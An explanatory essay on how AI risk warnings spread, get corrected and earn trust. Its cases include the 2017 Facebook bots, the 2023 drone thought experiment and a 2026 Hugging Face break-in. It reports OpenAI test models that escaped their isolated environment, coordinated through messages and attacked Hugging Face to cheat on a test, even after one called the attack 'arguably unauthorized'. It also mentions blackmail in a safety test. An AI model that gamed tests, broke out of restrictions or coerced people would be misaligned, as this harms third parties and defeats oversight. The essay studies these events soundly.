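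Facebook made the detail more striking in its announcement, writing that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". TheWrap's *Facebook Project’s Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers* quoted that phrase but added that the researchers "had to pause the experiment", which appears in neither the paper nor the announcement. By 1 August, the *Telegraph* had run the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the *Sun* was asking whether machines were taking over.

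BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that Facebook issued no statement to calm the coverage. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, objected to it in a post on 31 July, about six weeks after the announcement. A company spokesperson told eWEEK that the researchers had stopped the bots from creating a language because it "wasn't what they set out to investigate". They wanted bots that could negotiate with people.

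This story was hard to correct because part of it was true. The bots had drifted from English and the researchers had put a stop to it, so the story was wrong only about their motive. The Independent added a sentence in brackets explaining that nobody had panicked, but the article still said the company had chosen to "shut down the chats", so a reader who skipped the brackets would have missed the correction.

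The false version lasted for years, and *USA Today* was still fact-checking it in July 2021. In February 2026 a very similar panic broke out over Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, after some of them appeared to ask for private channels. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that someone investigated the three most popular screenshots, traced two to people marketing messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

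Batra told Kahn that the agents' training data would have included coverage of his 2017 experiment, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a false story about AI helped produce behaviour that people then took as confirmation of the story.

### The Air Force drone, 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated test in which a drone had learned to destroy missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to fire. When the operator refused, it attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do this, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

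*Vice* ran the story under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and Channel 4 reports that Fox News ran a similar one. On 2 June the society added a notice to its page saying Hamilton had told it that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, also quotes an Air Force spokesperson denying that any such simulation took place.

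By the standards of the meta-analyses, this was close to an ideal correction. It came about a day after the story took off, it came from the man who had told the story, and it explained where the drone had come from. The false version kept spreading anyway:

- *Vice* changed its headline, but Dillard (2023), in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, found an Instagram post with a screenshot of the old one.
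- TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* turned the imaginary death into a real one.
- Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023), in a copy dated 11 June, reports that people were still sharing the story after the clarification.

A few weeks later, Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* described the correction as "largely ignored". This is an impression, as nobody seems to have counted how many people saw each version. The correction did have some reach, since at least four fact-checkers and news organisations covered it.

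Some people who saw the correction doubted it. The blog Jabberwocking added the correction to a post about the drone but called it "very odd". The doubt was understandable because Hamilton had said "We trained the system", which is a strange way to describe a thought experiment, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny the story.

Other writers put the correction where later readers would see it. Willison (2023), who had copied the society's summary onto his blog, added an update below the quotation. In *AI and the military*, a forum thread about the conference, the original poster thanked a commenter for a rebuttal and left the thread up to give the rebuttal "visibility". Such updates do little for people who read the page before the correction appeared and did not return.

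Hamilton also stood by his warning in the correction. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. It is a mistake to remember the drone as proof that AI has turned on its operators, or to think the retraction showed that this could not happen.

### When the dismissal was wrong

The chatbot story also produced a correction that went too far. In *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), The Register rightly told journalists to calm down, but it denied in the article's web address that the bots had invented a new language, although Facebook's researchers had reported that they did. The denial is defensible if "language" means something as rich as English. In Kahn's example, one bot wrote "i i can i i i everything else", apparently to claim three items and leave the rest. But readers would have been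 wrong to conclude that journalists had made up the whole story.

Other research supports the original observation. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI found that AI agents developed a simple language of their own when they had to coordinate on tasks. Kahn notes that researchers have documented this repeatedly. He adds that future agents trained together might communicate in ways people would struggle to monitor, which is a real concern, though not the one in the 2017 headlines.

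The blackmail result is a more recent but less well-supported example. In May 2025, some Slashdot users called it fake. A month later, Anthropic published its code for a similar test and reported that other companies' models also engaged in blackmail. Anthropic ran both studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but outsiders could now run the test themselves.

Wrongful dismissals probably attract fewer formal corrections than false alarms. A commenter's remark that a result is only marketing is much harder for a fact-checker to investigate than a report that a drone killed its operator.

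### What authors can do beforehand

Researchers who publish a safety result are often advised to put its most important condition in the title, to try to make a later correction unnecessary. The closest test of this advice is the British trial of health press releases, in which better headlines and main claims had at most a small effect on the news. The main argument for doing this with AI results is that forum users tend to vote on a title without opening the link.

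The chain experiments did not test the advice to write a quotable sentence with the condition built in, because they did not compare quotation with paraphrase. The chatbot case, however, shows that journalists will pick up a striking phrase from an announcement. Facebook could have written, "The bots drifted into a shorthand that people couldn't read, so we changed the training to keep them speaking English." That is nearly as quotable as "developed their own language" and would have been harder to turn into a panic.

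The evidence that it helps to state what a result does not show is better, though it is only correlational and comes from health news. Most journalists still left the caveat out when the press release included it. Walter and Murphy also found that warning people before they met a false claim had less effect than rebutting it afterwards (0.16 against 0.38). A limitations paragraph is therefore a poor substitute for answering people once the errors appear.

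Researchers have also tested corrections in social media replies, though again on health claims. In experiments with a simulated Facebook feed, Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga found that people who saw other users correct a false claim about the Zika virus, with links to reliable sources, became less likely to believe it. Most people who read a thread never write in it, so an author who replies to one mistaken commenter may also correct hundreds of other readers.

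A quick correction probably does more than a polished one. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes prevented the most reposts when they appeared soon after the post, and that notes in simpler language were associated with larger reductions in reposts. An author who already knows the test conditions can reply within minutes, without waiting for raters to agree. But the reply may not calm anyone down. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that displaying a note raised anger in the replies to a post by 13.2 percent and moral outrage by 16 percent, though some of that anger may have been aimed at the person who posted the false claim.

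### Experts respond in September 2026

Answering is harder when people are reacting to a mixture of real incidents, personal estimates and rumours, with no single false claim to correct. On 16 September, eight days after Coxon's thread, UW News published *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026), in which five University of Washington researchers answered questions, starting with how alarming they found the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

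The experts disagreed about the break-ins. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, found them somewhat alarming because companies were running complex connected systems without standard safeguards, but she thought people had sensationalised the outcome as AI risk. Chirag Shah half agreed with critics who say the companies use fear to distract from present harms, but thought the security threat was real and could be more devastating. Their disagreement would have given readers an accurate picture of the field, though not a single verdict.

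Unlike a bare denial, the page offered another way to understand the events. Roesner attributed them to poor security rather than a runaway machine. Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, said the incidents might demonstrate an important new capability without establishing the broader risk that people inferred from them, because so much depended on the models' tools, access and safeguards. The introduction was less even-handed. It referred to "Terminator-esque claims" before presenting any of the researchers' views, which could put off the frightened readers the page was meant to help.

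A university news page could not realistically reach most of the people who had seen a thread with 169 million views, so its influence depended on what others quoted from it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wondered whether OpenAI was trying to look as scary as Anthropic, then called the behaviour concerning. Quoting only his first remark would make him seem sceptical and leave out his concern. Smith's remark that "we don't know enough about the cage the beast was in" is safer to quote on its own.

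## What this means for future warnings

A correct warning about AI can fail because people distrust the speaker or can't do anything with the message. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined how scientific advice reaches decision-makers, using cases such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. It concluded that advice has to be credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Advice is credible if its audience considers it technically sound. It is salient if it bears on a choice they can still make. It is legitimate if they think it came from a fair process that took their concerns seriously. For a public warning, legitimacy also depends on whether people think the speaker was entitled to give it.

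Advice can fail because it lacks just one of these. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, answered questions that its intended readers had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives, a complaint about legitimacy that better climate measurements would not have resolved.

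A 319-page AI system card may be accurate and still not help a head teacher decide whether pupils should use the model. If an American company publishes a sound test of a risk that affects everyone, people in other countries may still ask why that company gets to decide how much risk is acceptable. A citizens' assembly could debate that question fairly but lack the test results to say anything credible about it.

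Improving one quality can damage another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but other people may suspect political interference. Cash and colleagues add that people who can't check the science judge it by who took part and the organisation's record, and are more willing to accept advice if others already have. Forum readers who trust a highly ranked comment do much the same. But this evidence comes from case studies of environmental advice, and the paper does not establish how much of each quality is enough. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article from the same line of research, concludes only that advice with all three qualities is more likely to work.

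### Why a good warner is usually wrong

The track record of someone who warns of danger is one of the few things outsiders can check, but it is easy to misread when the danger is rare. Suppose a danger is present in 20 of 1,000 months, and a person who is good at spotting it raises the alarm in 90 percent of those months and 10 percent of the safe ones. The table compares this person with one who waits for stronger evidence and one who raises the alarm in a tenth of all months, chosen at random.

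| Warner | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 18 | 2 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Waits for stronger evidence | 12 | 8 | 29 | 29% |
| Random | 2 | 18 | 98 | 2% |

The good warner is wrong about five times out of six and raises as many false alarms as the random one, so someone who remembers only the false alarms could not tell the two warners apart. The second warner has a better reputation but misses four times as many dangers as the good one.

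A 15.5 percent chance of danger can still justify action. If a precaution would prevent the harm completely, it is worth taking when the harm would cost more than about 6.4 times as much as the precaution.

A short record is also weak evidence of a warner's skill. The good warner's first five warnings have a 43 percent chance of all being false, compared with 90 percent for the random warner's. A listener who at first thought the speaker was equally likely to be either one should still believe, after five false alarms, that there is about a one-in-three chance it is the good warner.

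Nobody knows these rates for AI, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI warning has failed. If nobody ever makes a weapon with the help of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's stricter safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. Other warnings contain no prediction. The AI Security Institute's December 2026 test showed that a model could break into a defended network, so a year without such an attack would not make that warning a false alarm. People who do make predictions can help by stating which event they expect, by when and with what probability. Others could then hold them to account, and it would be harder to accuse them unfairly of raising false alarms.

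### What false alarms do to people's behaviour

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from American tornado warnings. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. By that standard, 74 percent of warnings were false in the five years before the study *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

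*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between areas), a tornado would be expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people, other things being equal. The obvious explanation is that people there had stopped taking shelter, though the study did not measure behaviour.

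Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that when the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

Residents had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the ratings did not predict whether they acted. People may have learned from experience without being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ from other counties in some other way. The response rate was only 11 percent, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the results.

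A later survey of people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of what the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

People disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent of respondents described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, while 35 percent described one that nobody should have given. A few in the second group said that forecasters had lied. Online critics who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often mean the second kind. People's definitions did not predict whether they acted on a tornado warning, but those who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. People may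 therefore be more forgiving of an honest mistake when they already trust whoever gave the warning.

Researchers can control the number of false alarms in the laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. Even advice that followed this rule perfectly would often lead to salting on nights that stayed above freezing.

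InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), which reproduces a press release about the experiment, reports that 64 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms at the level of caution that made economic sense. When the researchers raised this to 68 percent, the students followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. Reducing false alarms slightly had no significant effect, and reducing them a lot also led to worse decisions. Giving the probability of freezing along with the advice helped more than reducing false alarms.

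The press release presents this as a finding about "the public", although the participants were 354 psychology students playing a game. The finding is still a reason to include a probability in a warning about AI. But the students' probabilities came from weather forecasts, which have a long track record, whereas an estimate such as Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction has no comparable record. People may be right to give such an estimate less weight, even though it looks just as precise.

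Warning less often may not help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later required stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which made them more likely to miss a storm. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties about equally, so they doubted that reducing one by increasing the other would save lives.

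### The influenza warning of 2009

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The virus had spread around the world, so the declaration was correct, but relatively few people died. A year later, the WHO was defending itself against the charge that it had caused a needless scare which profited drug companies.

*BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (CIDRAP News, 2010) describes a *British Medical Journal* report that three scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 advice on pandemic drugs and vaccines had received money from companies that stood to gain from it. The scientists had disclosed the payments in other publications, but WHO did not mention them in the advice. WHO also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on when to declare a pandemic. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary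 assembly called the response an "unjustified scare" that had wasted public money.

Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan responds to allegations of misconduct on flu pandemic* (2010) quotes a letter in which WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had entered her decision for even "one second". Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist, argued that few researchers study antiviral drugs and that many have worked with the drugs' manufacturers, so excluding everyone with such ties would exclude most of the expertise.

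An independent review that reported in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, according to AFP's *No evidence WHO in cahoots with vaccine makers* (2011). But Zarocostas reports in *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled* (2011) that the reviewers also found that WHO's procedures for handling conflicts of interest were inadequate and that it had failed to acknowledge legitimate reasons for some of the criticism. Outsiders in 2010 had no good way to find out that the accusation of corruption was unsupported.

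WHO said it had kept the names secret to protect the committee from industry pressure, but the secrecy made the committee's advice look less legitimate. The reviewers, by contrast, worked openly. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) describes full meetings that were open to governments and the press, and draft conclusions that the reviewers released for comment before they finished. The reviewers also warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, which readers could easily miss if they remembered 2009 only as a false alarm.

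The commercial interest is more direct in AI because some of the companies that issue warnings sell the technology they are warning about, so critics often call the warnings marketing. WHO's experience suggests that those who issue warnings should disclose their advisers and financial interests at the time. The review cleared WHO of the worst charge almost two years after the declaration.

### What happened at Hugging Face

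On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's internal network and reached some private data and login details. Until then, people had mostly read about AI models doing this in test scenarios and fiction. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public, and it did not know which model was responsible for the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

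OpenAI gave a full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing several models on difficult hacking problems, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. Many copies of the models were working separately, supposedly without access to the internet or to each other. They found ways around both restrictions, left each other messages and began to share the work. Some then searched outside companies' systems for the answers to the test. One copy wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

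OpenAI thinks the main motive was cheating. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems the copies discussed with each other. Most copies already had an answer the test would have accepted, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grading would also check how they had found it.

The models were looking for test answers, so it would be wrong to describe this as an AI trying to take over the internet. OpenAI had told them to solve hacking problems in an isolated environment, not to attack another company, so it would also be wrong to say that they only did what OpenAI had asked. The incident is therefore direct evidence that models can break out of such an environment and cause harm without being told to, but not of how often they would in ordinary use.

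Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate if "OpenAI" means some of its staff. A team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but by OpenAI's account, the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of these signs. A reader who saw only the headline could wrongly conclude that the company's leaders knew what was coming. Still, an internal warning failed before anyone could have warned the public.

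### Warnings from company leaders and from an incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the incident persuaded people whom company leaders could not. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

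In July, the script's case for worrying about catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that both liberals and conservatives then found future dangers much more plausible.

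This fits the distinction between credibility and legitimacy. A conservative who distrusts the men who run AI companies has little reason to accept their opinions about the future, but can still believe that a break-in happened when both the victim and the company responsible have confirmed it.

Several weaknesses limit what the focus groups can show:

- Engagious does not name a client or give the number of participants.
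- The document describes the aim as finding a persuasive case for safety rules, so this was preparation for a campaign and not neutral research.
- Other parts of the script changed as well. In August it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising.
- Neither round had a comparison group, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

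The result is a good reason to run a randomized experiment comparing the two versions, but it is not yet good evidence that incidents persuade conservatives in general. A vivid real incident may also mislead people into imagining a machine with goals that the models did not have. Participants who heard about the break-in began to mention films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and so did people commenting on Hugging Face's own disclosure, although the new script's reference to Hollywood may have encouraged this in the focus groups.

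Participants in July supported all six policies that Engagious described, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". If this pattern of support holds more widely, people will accept some precautions without first being convinced that AI could end humanity.

The August script began with present harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children, before moving on to catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that warnings about catastrophe need not distract people from present harms, because people who read headlines about catastrophe were no less concerned about those harms. Months of such headlines could have a different effect. But on the evidence so far, people can warn about both present and future dangers, and a warning that leaves out the present ones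 may seem less relevant.

### What companies gain and lose by disclosing

The public can learn of most safety results only if companies publish them. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that the reaction to the Claude blackmail test would discourage companies from publishing. Anthropic had published the result voluntarily and then faced a backlash on social media, where some people said the result made them distrust the company. Goldman thought rivals might conclude that it was safer to reveal less.

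Goldman's examples of less open companies cannot show that the backlash discouraged openness, because both predate the blackmail story. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, and Google published a thin one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Since the story, Anthropic at least has continued to publish long system cards with unflattering results.

Disclosure now also brings official attention. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which had each disclosed break-ins by their models.

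Regulators have good reason to investigate such incidents, but if they investigate only the companies that disclose them, they make silence more attractive. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal fees and lost sales, while hiding it would cost $40 million if someone found out and nothing otherwise. A company that cared only about money would stay silent if it thought the chance of discovery was below 25 percent.

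This may explain why some results are more likely to come out than others. OpenAI had little chance of hiding the July incident, since Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. A disturbing test result that only a few employees have seen is much easier to hide. Anthropic searched its own records and reported three more incidents, which is evidence that companies sometimes disclose what outsiders might never have found. But it did so just after OpenAI's disclosure, when people were already asking about such tests. Compulsory reporting with a heavy penalty for concealment would make disclosure depend less on companies' goodwill.

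Employees also affect the chance of discovery, which is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers attracted so much attention. According to the Associated Press, the company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

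The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the rules and the messages. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator even if they don't know who is right. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share and with whom.

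### Who could give the next warning

*The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But people who worry about AI may still distrust those who warn about it. The table compares five possible sources of warnings.

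| Warner | What they can see | What could bias them | Evidence on public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Their own models, records and unreleased systems | Sales, share prices and rules that would hurt rivals | Most Democrats and most Republicans have little or no confidence in them to develop AI responsibly |
| Employees | Their own part of one company | Shares, career plans, loyalty or a grievance | Little direct evidence |
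| Government institutes | Models that companies let them test, sometimes without safeguards | Governments that want investment or a political success | Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI, but this may not apply to technical institutes |
| Outside evaluators | What companies agree to show them | The need to keep that access, and the views of funders | Little direct evidence |
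| International panels | Mainly published research | Rival interests of the governments involved | Little direct evidence |

Among organizations that warn about AI risk, those with the best access to evidence tend to have the strongest vested interests. A company can read every message its models exchanged during an incident, but it also decides which ones to publish. An international panel has less to gain from any one company's success, but it may never learn of a result the company keeps private. Evaluators and government institutes are in between, and they are much less useful if companies can withdraw access after an unwelcome report.

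Groups that give the same warning can make up for each other's weaknesses if they have separate evidence. The Hugging Face case came close to this. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI later gave its own account, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. The last two accounts are not fully independent, because anyone studying what the models had done inside OpenAI's network needed OpenAI's records. But Hugging Face's evidence did not come from OpenAI, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI still has good reason to believe that the break-in happened.

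A warning that needs international action also has to seem fair to people outside the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. The *International AI Safety Report* is better placed for this than a company because its advisers come from more than 30 countries, but it takes a long time to produce. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face seven months after the cut-off date for evidence in the 2026 edition, so a government that consulted the report in August would have found nothing about the incident. The incident was not a loss of control in the report's sense, because people could still stop the models. The panel could publish faster if it consulted fewer countries, but it would lose some of the legitimacy that sets it apart from a company.
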